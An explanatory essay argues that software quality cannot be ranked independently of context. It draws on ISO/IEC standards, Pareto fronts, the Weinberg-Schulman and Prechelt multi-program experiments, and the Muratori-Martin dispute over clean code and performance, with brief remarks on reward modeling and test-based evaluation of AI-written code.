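# Why programs admit no context-free ranking of quality

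## What it means to rank programs by quality

Software quality is how well a program serves the people who use, run and maintain it. Programs that compute the same results can differ in speed, memory use, readability and handling of malformed input. Each way one program can be better or worse than another is a *quality attribute*. Ranking programs by quality means ordering them from best to worst by these attributes.

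Many programmers doubt that programs can be ranked by quality regardless of what they are for. javadots' 2007 blog post *Theory of Relativity* states that there is "no such thing as an absolutely good program". Programmers still argue in absolute terms about which design is better, and the post attributes this to a shared, unspoken assumption about what their project is meant to maximise.

Anyone who trains a model to write code has to make that assumption explicit. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards outputs that earn more of it. Because the reward is a single number (a *scalar reward*), it puts any two programs the model might write in a definite order during training, with one earning more or both earning the same. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues,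 2018) contrasts Atari games, where a score tracks how well the player is doing, with work such as software engineering, where the objective is available only indirectly, through what the user intends. For such work, the paper proposes training a reward model to learn what the user wants from their feedback on an agent's behaviour, and training the agent to increase the reward model's output.

Leike and colleagues limited their proposal to one agent and one user, setting aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade one user's preferences off against another's. For a single user with a single purpose, a learned reward may well capture the ranking that the user has in mind. But the same reward may not suit someone with another purpose, and even the single user may not have a complete ranking for the model to learn.

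The easiest way to measure a program's quality is to check whether it passes its tests, but this leaves a good deal out. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified poses real problems from open-source projects and automatically checks whether a model's changes pass the associated tests. The evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 such AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. METR does not present this as a fundamental limit on agents' abilities, because the agents dated from between mid-2024 and the second half of 2025 and,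 unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that this can happen with tests that accompany a change to an open-source project, because developers wrote them to check that one change, not every way of solving the problem. Somebody might design a better number than the test result, but whether any number could be good enough is a harder question that depends partly on what "quality" means.

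### Quality in the international standards

The joint software quality standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has included purpose in its definition of quality since the first edition. That edition, standard 9126, defined software quality by a product's "ability to satisfy stated or implied needs" (ISO/IEC, 1991) and described it under six characteristics: functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability. The importance of each characteristic varies with the class of software. Reliability matters most in a mission-critical system, efficiency in a time-critical real-time system, and usability in interactive software for end users. Importance also varies with the viewpoint, and a manager who cares about overall quality has to weight the characteristics to reflect the needs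 of the business.

Under ISO/IEC's 1991 procedure, an evaluator chooses a metric for each characteristic, measures the program, and maps the measured value to a rating level. The value alone does not show how well the program satisfies anybody, so someone must first divide the scale into ranges. ISO/IEC ruled out a universal scale: "Since quality refers to given needs, no general levels for rating are possible." The evaluator therefore defines the levels for each evaluation, and the procedure ends by judging the product acceptable or unacceptable, without placing it in a general ranking.

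Ten years later, ISO/IEC (2001) split the model into two parts, one for internal and external quality and one for *quality in use*, the combined effect of the six characteristics for the user. A manual from the software company Squoring reproduces the standard's explanation that quality in use is measured from the results of using the software in an environment, "rather than properties of the software itself". The manual also reproduces a related standard's caution that users' actual needs may differ from those anticipated in the requirements. Quality in use can therefore be lower after release than in the test environment, even if the program has not changed.

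The current standard for product quality, ISO/IEC 25010 (2023), raised the number of characteristics to nine, including security and the newly added safety. Many of the definitions refer to a context that the evaluator must supply. Performance efficiency, for instance, is the capability to work within specified limits of time and throughput, and to use resources efficiently, "under specified conditions". The companion standard on quality in use, ISO/IEC 25019 (2023), makes a specified context of use a prerequisite, and the evaluator has to specify it again when the context changes. An older list of in-use characteristics, reproduced in IRIT's *In use qualities from ISO/IEC 25010*, included "context coverage", or working well in many contexts, as one of five characteristics, alongside effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction and freedom from risk.

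These definitions are evidence of how a profession agreed to use the word "quality", but we cannot tell from them how often two programs swap rank when the context changes. A sceptic could fairly say that the committees wrote context into the definition, and that a general score might still predict most judgements.

Researchers who study code models have adopted the vocabulary. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) draws on standard 25010 for the non-functional requirements in its prompts (demands on how a program behaves rather than what it computes). *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, works with four of the nine characteristics. It uses one of them, correctness, as a control, on the reasoning that a technique that makes code faster or tidier by breaking it has not improved its quality. The practitioners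 in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) also regarded correctness as a prerequisite, and they ranked maintainability first among the remaining qualities. Following this convention, every program in the examples below is correct.

### The two parts of the claim

A program's *context* is the requirements, users, deployment environment and likely future changes against which someone judges it. A *context-free ranking* orders programs by quality in a way that holds in every context. (The term is unrelated to context-free grammars.) The claim that no such ranking exists, or at least none that a single number could express, has two parts.

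The *context part* is the claim that no function of the program alone gives the right ranking in every context. Any such function f assigns programs p and q values that don't change with context, so it always ranks them in the same order. If p is the better program in one context and q in another, f is wrong in at least one of them. The attributes that matter change from one kind of project to another. Ko observes in *Quality*, a textbook chapter, that flight automation software should be reliable but need not be easy to learn, since its operators receive training, whereas a video game should be learnable and fun but can ship with a few defects.

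The *trade-off part* concerns comparisons within one context. Even when the requirements, users, environment and likely changes are all fixed, competing attributes may order programs only partially, leaving some pairs in which neither program is at least as good as the other. No single number per program can represent such a pair faithfully, because two numbers are always either equal or ordered, so they would add a relation that the comparison lacks. Ko gives examples of competing attributes. Users have to learn more to use a secure system, and a robust program probably contains more code to maintain.

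The javadots blogger treated the two problems as one, moving directly from conflicting measures to the conclusion that quality is relative to the project. But the problems need different remedies. If a ranking fails because context is missing, the remedy is to gather that context by asking the users, reading the requirements and measuring the workload. If two programs remain incomparable when all of that is known, more information of the same kind will not help, and someone must decide which attribute to favour or else keep both programs.

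### Dominance and the Pareto front

Take four invented programs for one task, with scores for speed and clarity in one fixed context. Higher is better.

| Program | Speed | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

One program *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every attribute considered and better on at least one. In symbols, with s_i(p) for the score of program p on attribute i, p dominates q when s_i(p) ≥ s_i(q) for every i and s_i(p) > s_i(q) for some i. C dominates D, which makes D a poor choice, but no other pair stands in this relation. A is faster than C but less clear, B is slower than C but clearer, and A and B differ even more on both attributes. Two programs are *incomparable* in an ordering if neither is at least as good as the other in that ordering, as is the case for these pairs. Even A and D are incomparable, since D scores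 3 on clarity and A scores 1.

An order is *total* if every pair can be compared, and *partial* if some pairs may be incomparable. Dominance orders these four programs only partially, because C dominates D but the other five pairs are incomparable. The *Pareto front* is the set of programs that no other program in the collection dominates, here A, B and C. Four programs can be ranked in 24 ways, of which 12 place C ahead of D, and dominance gives no reason to prefer any of those 12 over the others. A weighted sum of the scores would impose an order, but weighted sums also have weaknesses.

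Incomparable programs are not equal in quality. If A and B were equal, any improvement to A would make it better than B. But if A's speed rises from 9 to 10, neither program dominates the other.

The verdicts also depend on which attributes are counted. Suppose D needs less memory than C. Once memory counts, C no longer dominates D, and all four programs are on the front. Adding an attribute can remove dominance, but it can never make two incomparable programs comparable, because they still conflict on the original attributes. A longer list therefore tends to leave fewer pairs in order. *Beyond Passing Tests* leaves out reliability and compatibility because they can rarely be measured on small coding tasks. That is reasonable, but a program that dominates another on the remaining characteristics might not do so on all nine.

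### The context inside a running time

A program's clarity depends on the reader. Speed can be measured with a stopwatch, but a comparison of speeds also depends on context. Suppose one program takes 2n² nanoseconds to process n items and another takes 100·n·log₂(n). The second has a larger constant, but its running time grows more slowly, so which program is faster depends on n.

| Items (n) | 2n² program | 100·n·log₂(n) program |
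|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 microseconds | 3.3 microseconds |
| 100 | 20 microseconds | 66 microseconds |
| 1,000 | 2 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 2 seconds |

The times are equal when 2n² = 100·n·log₂(n), which simplifies to n = 50·log₂(n), or about n = 440. The quadratic program is faster from two items up to that point, and the other program is faster beyond it, by a growing margin. A careful reader of both programs can derive both formulas without knowing how the programs will be used, but needs to know n to tell which program is faster for the job.

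Ranking the programs is harder when input sizes vary. If one call in a million brings a million items and the rest bring a hundred, the quadratic program is faster on almost every call, but its average time is about 2 milliseconds, compared with 0.07 milliseconds for the other program. Judging on speed alone, a person waiting at a screen for one ordinary answer would choose the quadratic program, while an operator paying for total machine time would choose the other.

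### How either part could hold alone

The running times show that a ranking can depend on context even without a trade-off between attributes. If speed is the only attribute and each context fixes one value of n, then every context has a total order, because either one program is faster or they take the same time. But the order at 100 items is reversed at 1,000, so no context-free ranking exists.

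For the converse, suppose each of A, B, C and D kept the same speed and clarity scores on every machine and with every reader. Suppose also that nobody cared about anything else, and that no context settled how much clarity a given gain in speed was worth. C would then be better than D in every context, and every other pair would always be incomparable. This ranking is context-free, but it is partial, and no single number per program can represent it.

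A fuller account of a project sometimes reveals how much clarity a unit of speed is worth. The weights that ISO/IEC in 1991 expected a manager to assign are then facts about the context. For example, if a contract requires an answer within 50 milliseconds and nobody gains from a faster one, the requirement fixes the value of speed on either side of the limit. In other projects, two managers could read the same requirements, know the same users and machines, expect the same changes, and still choose different weights without either being mistaken. The trade-off part of the claim concerns these projects, where the weights are the manager's decision and programs may remain incomparable even when the context is fully described.

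### What would count as evidence

Taken strictly, the context part needs only one genuine reversal to be true, and the two running times provide it. How much the reversal matters is an empirical question. The strongest evidence against the context part would be a score, computed from the program alone, that agreed with well-informed judgements under different requirements, for different users, on different machines and after different changes. If such a score ordered 95 pairs in 100 correctly wherever it was tried, the strict claim would still be true but would rarely matter in practice. A reversal counts as evidence for the context part only if both programs do the same task, the context is what changed between the two comparisons, and the difference is larger than the noise in the measurements or in the judges.

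Two findings would count against the trade-off part. One is that attributes rise together, so that in ordinary collections of programs one member dominates the rest and the front shrinks to a single point. The other is that people who share a context give the same answers when comparing programs that differ on several attributes, and that their answers are consistent from pair to pair. This would suggest that the context had fixed the rate of exchange between attributes.

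A front with several programs on it is weaker support for the trade-off part than it seems, because it includes only programs that somebody happened to write. A new program E with scores (9, 9) would dominate all four programs above. Ko holds that some conflicts are unavoidable, such as the one between security and ease of learning. But the practitioners in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* left open whether trade-offs among non-functional qualities are inherent, and thought them less explored than trade-offs between correctness and any one of those qualities. How strongly a particular front supports the trade-off part therefore depends on how hard people have tried to write a program that dominates those on it.

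## Requirements: two experiments with many programs for one task

Few organisations pay several teams to solve the same problem, so collections of real programs for a single task are rare. Two experiments produced them. Gerald Weinberg and Edward Schulman gave every team the same problem but set each one a different goal. Lutz Prechelt gathered 80 programs written to one specification and published measurements of them all.

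### Five teams, five objectives

In *Goals and Performance in Computer Programming* (1974), Weinberg and Schulman had five teams of programmers write the same program, with each team told to optimise a different objective: low memory use, readable output, readable code, few statements or short programming time. They then ranked every team on all five objectives. The ranks below, where 1 is the best, follow the table that Steve McConnell reproduces in his programming handbook *Code Complete* (second edition, 2004).

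| What the team had to optimise | Memory use | Readable output | Readable code | Fewest statements | Programming time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory use | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Readable output | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Readable code | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewest statements | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Programming time | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Four of the five teams came first on their own objective. The team told to write readable code came second on that objective to the team told to produce readable output. Every team finished fourth or fifth on at least one objective. Even the readable-output team, which won on both output and code readability, came last on memory use and number of statements.

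The columns matter more than the rows for the claim that quality depends on context. Each column ranks the same five results, and four different teams come first in at least one column. A client short of memory and a client whose staff must read the output would be right to choose different programs from this collection.

Some of the columns are similar. The ranks for memory use and number of statements differ only in the order of the top two teams, and the two readability columns have the same teams in first, second and fourth place. The five objectives are therefore closer to two or three groups than to five independent demands, and a client who switched to a similar objective might well keep the same program.

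The experiment had only one team per objective, so the effect of each instruction can't be separated from the ability of the team that received it. The table also gives only ranks, so a second-place program could be nearly as good as the first or several times worse. Still, chance is a poor explanation for four teams coming first on their own objectives. If the instructions had made no difference, and each team had been equally likely to take any of the five ranks on its own objective, four or more first places would have occurred about 7 times in 1,000. (This treats the five results as independent, which is only roughly true because some columns are so similar.) The table is therefore decent evidence that programmers deliver what they are asked for, but weak evidence about any single rank outside a team's own objective.

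*Techniques for Improving Software Quality*, O'Reilly's extract from McConnell's book, draws the lesson for managers that setting explicit quality objectives is a powerful way to improve software.

### Adding up the ranks

A client who cares about all five objectives might add up each team's ranks and choose the team with the lowest total. Two teams tied on programming time, and McConnell's table gives both a 3. If they share second and third place instead, each gets 2.5, and the totals are as follows. The last column shows the totals after removing the programming-time team and ranking the other four again.

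| What the team had to optimise | Total, five teams | Total, four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest statements | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Readable code | 14 | 13 |
| Readable output | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| Memory use | 16 | 14 |
| Programming time | 17 | – |

The fewest-statements team wins narrowly only because of how the tie was scored. If each tied team were given a 3, it would share first place, with a total of 14, with the readable-code team, which did not win any column.

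Adding ranks assumes that the five objectives matter equally and that every step in rank is worth the same, whether from first to second on memory or from fourth to fifth on readability. Neither assumption comes from the data. If the client counts readable code twice, the order of the top three reverses, with the readable-output team first at 15.5, the readable-code team second at 16 and the fewest-statements team third at 16.5.

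A team's total also depends on which other teams took part. With all five teams, the readable-code team is ahead of the readable-output team. Removing the programming-time team, which came last overall, puts the readable-output team ahead, 11.5 to 13, although neither program has changed. The programming-time team had beaten the readable-output team on three objectives and the readable-code team on only one, so removing it helps the readable-output team more.

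Dominance does not require weights. No team in the table dominates another on all five objectives, so all five teams are on the Pareto front. But programming time describes how a program was produced, and a client who buys a finished program may not care about it. The readable-code team beats the programming-time team on each of the other four objectives (3 to 4, 2 to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 4), so the programming-time team is on the front only because programming time is included as an objective.

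### Eighty programs for one specification

Researchers can use Prechelt's data to study this effect with measurements instead of ranks. *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl* (Prechelt, 2000) compares 80 programs by 74 programmers. The task, called phonecode, turns telephone numbers into words that are easier to remember. Each digit stands for one to three letters. The program loads a dictionary of 73,113 words, reads a file of telephone numbers, and prints every sequence of words whose letters match a number. Where no word fits, it may copy one digit. With the small dictionary supplied for testing, the number 4824 gives "Torf", "fort" and "Tor 4".

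Half of the programs came from a controlled experiment in 1997 and 1998, in which computer science master's students wrote 5 programs in C, 11 in C++ and 24 in Java. Volunteers who answered a call on internet newsgroups in late 1999 wrote the other 40, in the scripting languages Perl (13), Python (13), Rexx (4) and Tcl (10). Prechelt ran all 80 on the same workstation. He recorded run time, memory use, program length, the percentage of correct outputs and the hours each programmer had worked.

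No group of languages was best at everything. The scripts took a median of 3.1 hours to write, compared with 10.0 hours for the other programs, and were about half as long. But a typical script used about twice as much memory as a C or C++ program, and a typical Java program used about twice as much as a script. C and C++ programs loaded the dictionary three to four times faster than Java programs and five to ten times faster than scripts. In the search that followed, the scripts tended to be faster than the Java programs, though the differences between groups in this phase were not statistically significant. Prechelt found no clear difference in reliability.

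The two groups of programmers worked under different conditions. The students had to pass an acceptance test that limited time and memory, while the volunteers received the main test data with the correct outputs. Some volunteers thought about the problem for days before they started timing their work. Both groups were told that correctness came first, but the call to volunteers also listed program length, readability, elegance, memory and run time among the properties of interest. Given Weinberg and Schulman's result, this difference in stated goals is a reason for caution in comparing languages. Prechelt advised readers to discount small differences between languages.

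These problems matter less for comparisons between finished programs. A program's length and memory use on a given machine are the same whoever wrote it and whatever the instructions were. The exception is the number of hours worked, which the volunteers reported themselves.

Individual programs also varied more than the language medians suggest. To measure the spread, Prechelt divided the median run time of the slower half of each group by that of the faster half. The ratio was about 4 for scripts, 18 for Java and 35 for C and C++. Somebody choosing a program for this task would therefore learn more from measuring it than from knowing its language.

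### One specification, several sets of requirements

Even among programs written to the same specification, the best one depended on how the client would use it. One C++ program loaded the dictionary in 1 second but needed almost 5 minutes to finish a file of 1,000 numbers. A Tcl program took 22 seconds to load and finished the same file in 28 seconds. The C++ program would probably finish first for a handful of numbers, but the Tcl program was about ten times faster for a thousand. These real programs show the same kind of reversal as the two invented running times.

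Unusual input caused a sharper reversal. Prechelt's main test file contained 1,000 random telephone numbers, each with at least one digit. A second file also included "numbers" made up only of dashes and slashes, which the specification permits but few readers would expect. Twelve of the 24 Java programs and four of the scripts crashed at the first such number, about a tenth of the way through the expected output. One Python program processed the ordinary file in 5 seconds and another took 7, but the faster one crashes on a line of dashes and the slower one doesn't. Their ranking therefore depends on whether every number is sure to contain a digit.

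Thirteen further programs failed only on the three numbers without digits. Prechelt traced these failures to his own specification, which left unclear whether such a number should produce an empty result or no output, and whether an empty result should end in a space. He counted these programs as correct. A client whose other software needed one particular format might have decided differently, and would then have had a different set of acceptable programs to rank.

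### Finding the front by hand

Of the 80 programs, 51 reached at least 98 per cent on both test files, the level that Prechelt treated as correct. The table is limited to these programs to keep correctness out of the comparison, and it shows nine of them, at least one per language. Lower is better in every column. Run times are for the file of 1,000 ordinary numbers, and length is the number of lines of code, excluding comments.

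| Program | Run time (seconds) | Memory (kilobytes) | Length (lines) | Working time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ I | 2 | 22,680 | 243 | 11.9 |
| Perl | 5 | 25,408 | 49 | 1.6 |
| Python I | 7 | 13,632 | 60 | 2.4 |
| Python II | 7 | 17,320 | 42 | 5.5 |
| C++ II | 9 | 3,448 | 221 | 15.2 |
| Java | 21 | 22,328 | 232 | 18.1 |
| C | 45 | 2,952 | 237 | 7.3 |
| Tcl | 47 | 17,672 | 44 | 0.6 |
| Rexx | 49 | 8,968 | 53 | 0.9 |

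Start with run time and memory. Because the rows are sorted by run time, finding the front takes one pass down the memory column. A program is on the front if it uses less memory than every program above it. (Where two run times are equal, the program with less memory goes first.)

C++ I is the fastest, so it is on the front. Perl is slower and uses more memory, so C++ I dominates it. Python I uses less memory than any program above it in the table, so it joins the front. Python II has the same run time as Python I but uses more memory, so Python I dominates it. C++ II uses less memory than every program above it and also joins. Java does not, so it stays off the front. C joins because it uses the least memory in the table. Tcl and Rexx are slower than C and use more memory, so C dominates them. The front consists of C++ I, Python I, C++ II and C.

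Program length also matters, because somebody will have to read and maintain the code, and adding it as a third attribute expands the front from four programs to seven. Only C++ I dominated Perl, and it is 243 lines long against Perl's 49, so Perl joins the front. Python II joins because it has 42 lines and Python I, which had dominated it, has 60. Rexx joins because C++ II and C, which had both dominated it, are each more than four times as long. Tcl has only 44 lines, but Python II still dominates it because it is shorter, faster and uses less memory. Python I still dominates Java because it is better on all three attributes.

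If the client also counts working time, the Tcl program joins the set, because its author needed 0.6 hours, the shortest time in the table. Only the Java program is still left out. This doesn't support a general conclusion about Java, since it is one program in a language that was new when the students used it.

A different program is best on each of the four attributes: C++ I on run time, C on memory, Python II on length and Tcl on working time. The same four would lead if the table listed all 51 correct programs, except that another C++ program ties with C++ I at 2 seconds. No program in Prechelt's collection is best on all four, even though he, unlike Weinberg and Schulman, did not ask his programmers to pursue separate objectives.

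### What another attribute can and cannot do

When another attribute was counted, Perl, Python II, Rexx and Tcl joined the front and no program left it. As with the four invented programs, some pairs in which one program had dominated the other became incomparable, and every pair that was already incomparable stayed so. A dominated program can join the front if it is better on the added attribute than every program that used to dominate it.

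Adding an attribute can remove a program from the front only if that program tied exactly with another on all the earlier attributes. For example, the two C++ programs that run in 2 seconds are both on the front when only run time counts. When memory also counts, C++ I dominates the other program, which needs 23,336 kilobytes. When length counts too, the other program returns to the front because it has 205 lines and C++ I has 243. Exact ties on every attribute become rare as attributes are added, so in practice a longer list usually enlarges the front or leaves it unchanged.

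The next table repeats the calculation for all 51 correct programs, because it is easy to choose nine that make the effect look large. The last column gives the average size of a front among 51 programs whose attributes are statistically unrelated and have no exact ties.

| Attributes counted | Front among the nine | Front among all 51 | Average for 51 if attributes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
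| Run time and memory | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Also length | 7 | 12 | 11.0 |
| Also working time | 8 | 18 | 19.5 |

For two attributes, the average in the last column comes from the same pass down a sorted list. The program in position k is on the front if it has the lowest memory use of the first k programs. If memory use is unrelated to speed, the chance of this is 1 in k. Adding these chances gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/51, or about 4.5. A similar but longer sum gives the averages for three and four attributes.

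The real fronts are close to these averages. Unrelated qualities would produce a front of about 18 programs, which weakens the case that good qualities conflict with each other. Either way, a client is left with 18 programs and cannot use dominance to choose between them. But there is more hope of writing a single program that is good at everything if the qualities are unrelated than if they conflict.

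### Do the attributes conflict?

Prechelt directly tested the rule of thumb that a faster program needs more memory. The rule held in C, C++ and Java, where the correlations between memory and run time (both on logarithmic scales) were −0.51, −0.71 and −0.25. Among the scripts the correlation was 0.3, so scripts that used more memory tended to be slower too. The fronts for run time and memory fit this pattern, with 4 of the 12 correct C and C++ programs on their group's front but only 3 of the 32 correct scripts on theirs. For these two attributes, the evidence from the scripts leans against the trade-off part.

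The designs of the programs help to explain the difference. Most script programmers stored the dictionary in an associative array, a built-in structure that finds an entry from its key, so they had to write little search code and their programs were short. Nearly all the C, C++ and Java programmers used either a simple array or a tree. The array of words was easy to program but slow, because the program checked about a tenth of the dictionary for each digit. The tree, with a branch for each digit, was the most efficient design, but building it took many more statements, and in Java its many objects also used a lot of memory. Programmers choosing between the simple array and the tree therefore had to give up either speed or brevity.

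These programmers could have used the hash tables in the C++ and Java libraries, which do the same job as associative arrays, but Prechelt reports that none of them did. A program that used one might have been both short and fast. The volunteers had instructions not to over-optimise and to send in their first reasonable solution. Another week of work might therefore have produced a program that dominates several of those on Prechelt's front, so the data don't show whether the task itself makes the conflict unavoidable.

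Small differences can change the size of a front, which is another reason not to give the exact number too much weight. Among all 51 programs, the fifth member of the two-attribute front is a C program that takes 3 seconds and uses 22,496 kilobytes. C++ I is a second faster and needs less than 1 per cent more memory. Prechelt's run times are in whole seconds, and few clients would notice either difference. Ignoring memory differences below 1 per cent would remove the C program from the front.

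### The age of the data

Both studies are old, and programmers today use different machines, compilers and languages, so the run times above are poor evidence of how fast Python or Java is now. Even at the time, a small change in the tools could make a large difference. Prechelt's *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (2000), the journal version of the study, notes that the Rexx programs would run about four times faster if somebody recompiled the interpreter with a larger hash table, which would take negligible extra memory.

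This objection would defeat a claim about which language is best. It matters less here, because the argument about adding attributes uses only the order of the scores and would hold for any measurements. With the faster interpreter, for example, the Rexx program in the table would need about 12 seconds instead of 49. C++ II would still dominate it on run time and memory, and the Rexx program would still join the front once length was counted.

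Modern libraries may have made it easier to write a short, fast program that uses little memory. If so, a new collection of phonecode programs could have a smaller front than the one from 2000, but neither study can show whether it would.

### From a front to a choice

A client with definite requirements may not need to choose among all the programs on a front. Suppose the client needs 1,000 numbers converted within 10 seconds, has 20,000 kilobytes of memory available, and otherwise wants the shortest program. Six of the 51 correct programs meet both limits, and Python II is the shortest of them at 42 lines. If the memory limit falls to 4,000 kilobytes, only C++ II meets both limits, although it is more than five times as long as Python II. Asking the client for more detail is useful here because the requirements determine which program to choose.

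Another client may want a program that is fast, short and small in memory, but have no limits for any of the three and no view on how much of one to give up for another. For this client, 12 programs remain even when the context is fully known, and somebody has to choose among them. Choosing between C++ II and Python I, for instance, means deciding whether 161 fewer lines are worth 10,184 more kilobytes of memory.

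## Users: a dispute over fast code and readable code

Whether 161 fewer lines are worth 10,184 more kilobytes depends partly on who is affected. Programmers read the lines, somebody pays for the machine, and users wait if the program is slow. In 2023 two experienced programmers, Casey Muratori and Robert C. Martin, argued in public about how to weigh these effects. Muratori, who comes from game development, measured how slowly one popular style of readable code runs and concluded that programmers should abandon most of its rules. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* promotes readable code, accepted the measurements but not the conclusion.

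### One sum, three programs

Muratori said in an interview, SE Radio's *Casey Muratori on Clean Code Horrible Performance* (2023), that he made the demonstration as a bonus video for a course on what affects the speed of code. The video's transcript, *"Clean" Code, Horrible Performance* (2023), takes its example from the literature on clean code. Muratori wrote three C++ versions of a program that adds up the areas of a list of squares, rectangles, triangles and circles.

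The first version follows the advice to use *polymorphism*: the main loop gets every shape's area with the same call, and each kind of shape supplies its own formula. C++ does this with *virtual functions*. The loop follows a pointer to the shape, reads a second pointer to a table of the shape's functions, finds the address of the area function there, and jumps to it.

The second version stores every shape in the same kind of record, with a type, a width and a height. One function contains all four formulas, and a *switch statement* selects the right one by type.

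The third version uses a pattern that is easy to see when the formulas are side by side. Every area is k × width × height, where k is 1 for a square or rectangle, 1/2 for a triangle, and π for a circle whose record holds the radius as both width and height. The program looks up k in a table with one entry per type and multiplies it by the width and height.

| Version | Cycles per shape | Speed relative to virtual functions | The same, with a corner count added |
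|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual functions | about 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch statement | 24 | 1.5 times | nearly 2 times |
| Lookup table | 3.0 to 3.5 | 10 times or more | nearly 15 times |

A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. The slowest version takes roughly 32 more cycles than the fastest, or 10 nanoseconds at 3.2 billion cycles a second.

Muratori gives two reasons why the switch statement is faster than virtual functions. Records of equal size can sit side by side in memory, so the loop has no pointers to follow. The compiler also has every formula available and can optimise the loop as a whole, whereas it has to treat a virtual function as unknown until the program is running. The lookup table probably gains so much more because it removes the choice between formulas. A processor starts later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, so at a switch statement it has to predict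 which formula comes next, and it loses time when the prediction is wrong. With the table, every shape goes through the same multiplications. This also suits AVX instructions, which process several numbers at once, and a lightly optimised AVX version widened the gap to between 20 and 25 times.

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Muratori divided each area by one more than the shape's number of corners. The first version needed another virtual call for every shape. The third needed only new values of k, which were 1/5 for squares and rectangles, 1/8 for triangles and π for circles. Muratori inferred that clean code slows programs more as problems become more complex. Two experiments are weak evidence for that, and the second used a corner count, which can be absorbed into k. A triangle's perimeter could not be absorbed this way, because its base and height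 do not determine it.

Muratori called the measurements rough, but a tenfold difference is too large to be noise. A bigger limitation is that each function does only a few multiplications, so most of the time is spent reaching the function. Martin made this point with a payroll program, where calculating someone's pay takes far longer than finding the right function. If the calculation took 10,000 cycles, saving 11 by replacing the virtual call with a switch statement would make it about 0.1 per cent faster.

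### Martin's reply and the points of agreement

In a written exchange with Muratori, Martin agreed that virtual functions waste nanoseconds but argued that few programs need them. By his estimate, most software systems use less than 1 per cent of a modern processor's power, and an organisation that needs more can cheaply add processors. He concluded that most organisations should save their programmers' time rather than processor time.

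Muratori answered with a list of the software he uses, including Word, Chrome, Visual Studio and Linux. Martin accepted that all of these have parts where microseconds matter, and that many have parts where nanoseconds do. But he thought the requirement varied within each program. A browser has to draw a complex page quickly, while its preferences dialog can be slower. On this view, even a single program needs different rankings for different parts.

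They then found an example in the web-based text editor they were using. Muratori noticed that it became sluggish whenever a paragraph grew long, and he traced the delay to a feature for inserting emoji, which appeared to scan backwards through the paragraph after every keystroke. Typing a colon stopped the scan early, and Martin wrote part of his next reply with colons between the words. Martin blamed a poor algorithm, which no amount of care over virtual functions would have fixed. He also conceded Muratori's broader point that the programmer had not thought about how people would use the code.

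Muratori and Martin agreed on more than their opening positions suggested. Both wanted descriptive names and valued tests. Muratori complained that a nine-hour lecture series by Martin did not discuss performance, and Martin called this a fair criticism. Martin replied that Muratori's video had considered only speed.

They disagreed about whether virtual functions save programmers any time. Both accepted that a program with n types and m operations needs up to n × m pieces of code, which virtual functions group by type and switch statements group by operation. Grouping by type makes it easy to add a type, such as a new shape, while grouping by operation makes it easy to add an operation, such as a corner count.

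Martin thought that virtual functions had the further advantage of keeping a program's main logic independent of low-level details. Muratori showed that programmers can hide those details without virtual functions. He then sketched an interface between an operating system and its device drivers, in which each driver has one function that receives a code for the operation. When solid-state drives introduced the "trim" operation, older drivers with such an interface could have ignored the code for it. With a virtual function for each operation, someone would have had to recompile or wrap every old driver.

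Martin liked the design and took it as proof that they agreed, because both would use switch statements when operations are added faster than types. Muratori rejected this summary because new drivers appear far more often than new operations, so Martin's rule would have favored the virtual functions.

Neither man had measurements of programmers' time, and Martin said that neither could prove his case mathematically. The evidence is therefore uneven, with measured cycle counts on one side and decades of experience on the other. The missing measurements don't show that the effect on programmers' time is small, but they leave open whether this example involves a trade-off at all. Muratori regards the lookup table as simpler than the virtual functions as well as faster, since it has fewer lines and operations. If he is right, it dominates them on speed and clarity. Martin thought that programmers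 would expect the usual formulas and would have to stop and check the unfamiliar one, which would make the two programs incomparable on those attributes.

### Putting prices on the costs

Suppose Martin is right about the lookup table, and it adds two hours a year to programmers' reading, at $100 an hour. Suppose also that it saves 10 nanoseconds per call and that a processor core costs $0.05 an hour. The extra reading costs $200 a year, which would buy 4,000 core-hours, or 1.44 × 10⁷ core-seconds. The table therefore breaks even at 1.44 × 10¹⁵ calls a year, or about 4 × 10¹² a day.

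At that volume, the version with virtual functions would keep one core busy for about 12 hours a day just calculating areas. Most programs calculate far fewer. For a program that adds up ten million areas every hour, switching to the table would save about one cent a year. On these assumptions, Martin's advice is right for nearly everyone who pays only for machines and programmers.

The result is very sensitive to the two hours of reading time, the least certain number in the calculation. The table would be cheaper at any number of calls if it took no longer to read than the virtual functions.

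If a person is waiting for the result, and that person's time is valued at the programmer's rate of $100 an hour, an hour of waiting costs 2,000 times as much as an hour on a core. The break-even point then falls to about 2 × 10⁹ calls a day. If each request adds up ten million areas, the virtual functions take about 0.11 seconds and the table about 0.01, and two hundred requests a day are enough to justify the table. Adding processors, as Martin suggested, would not shorten this wait unless the program could divide the work between them.

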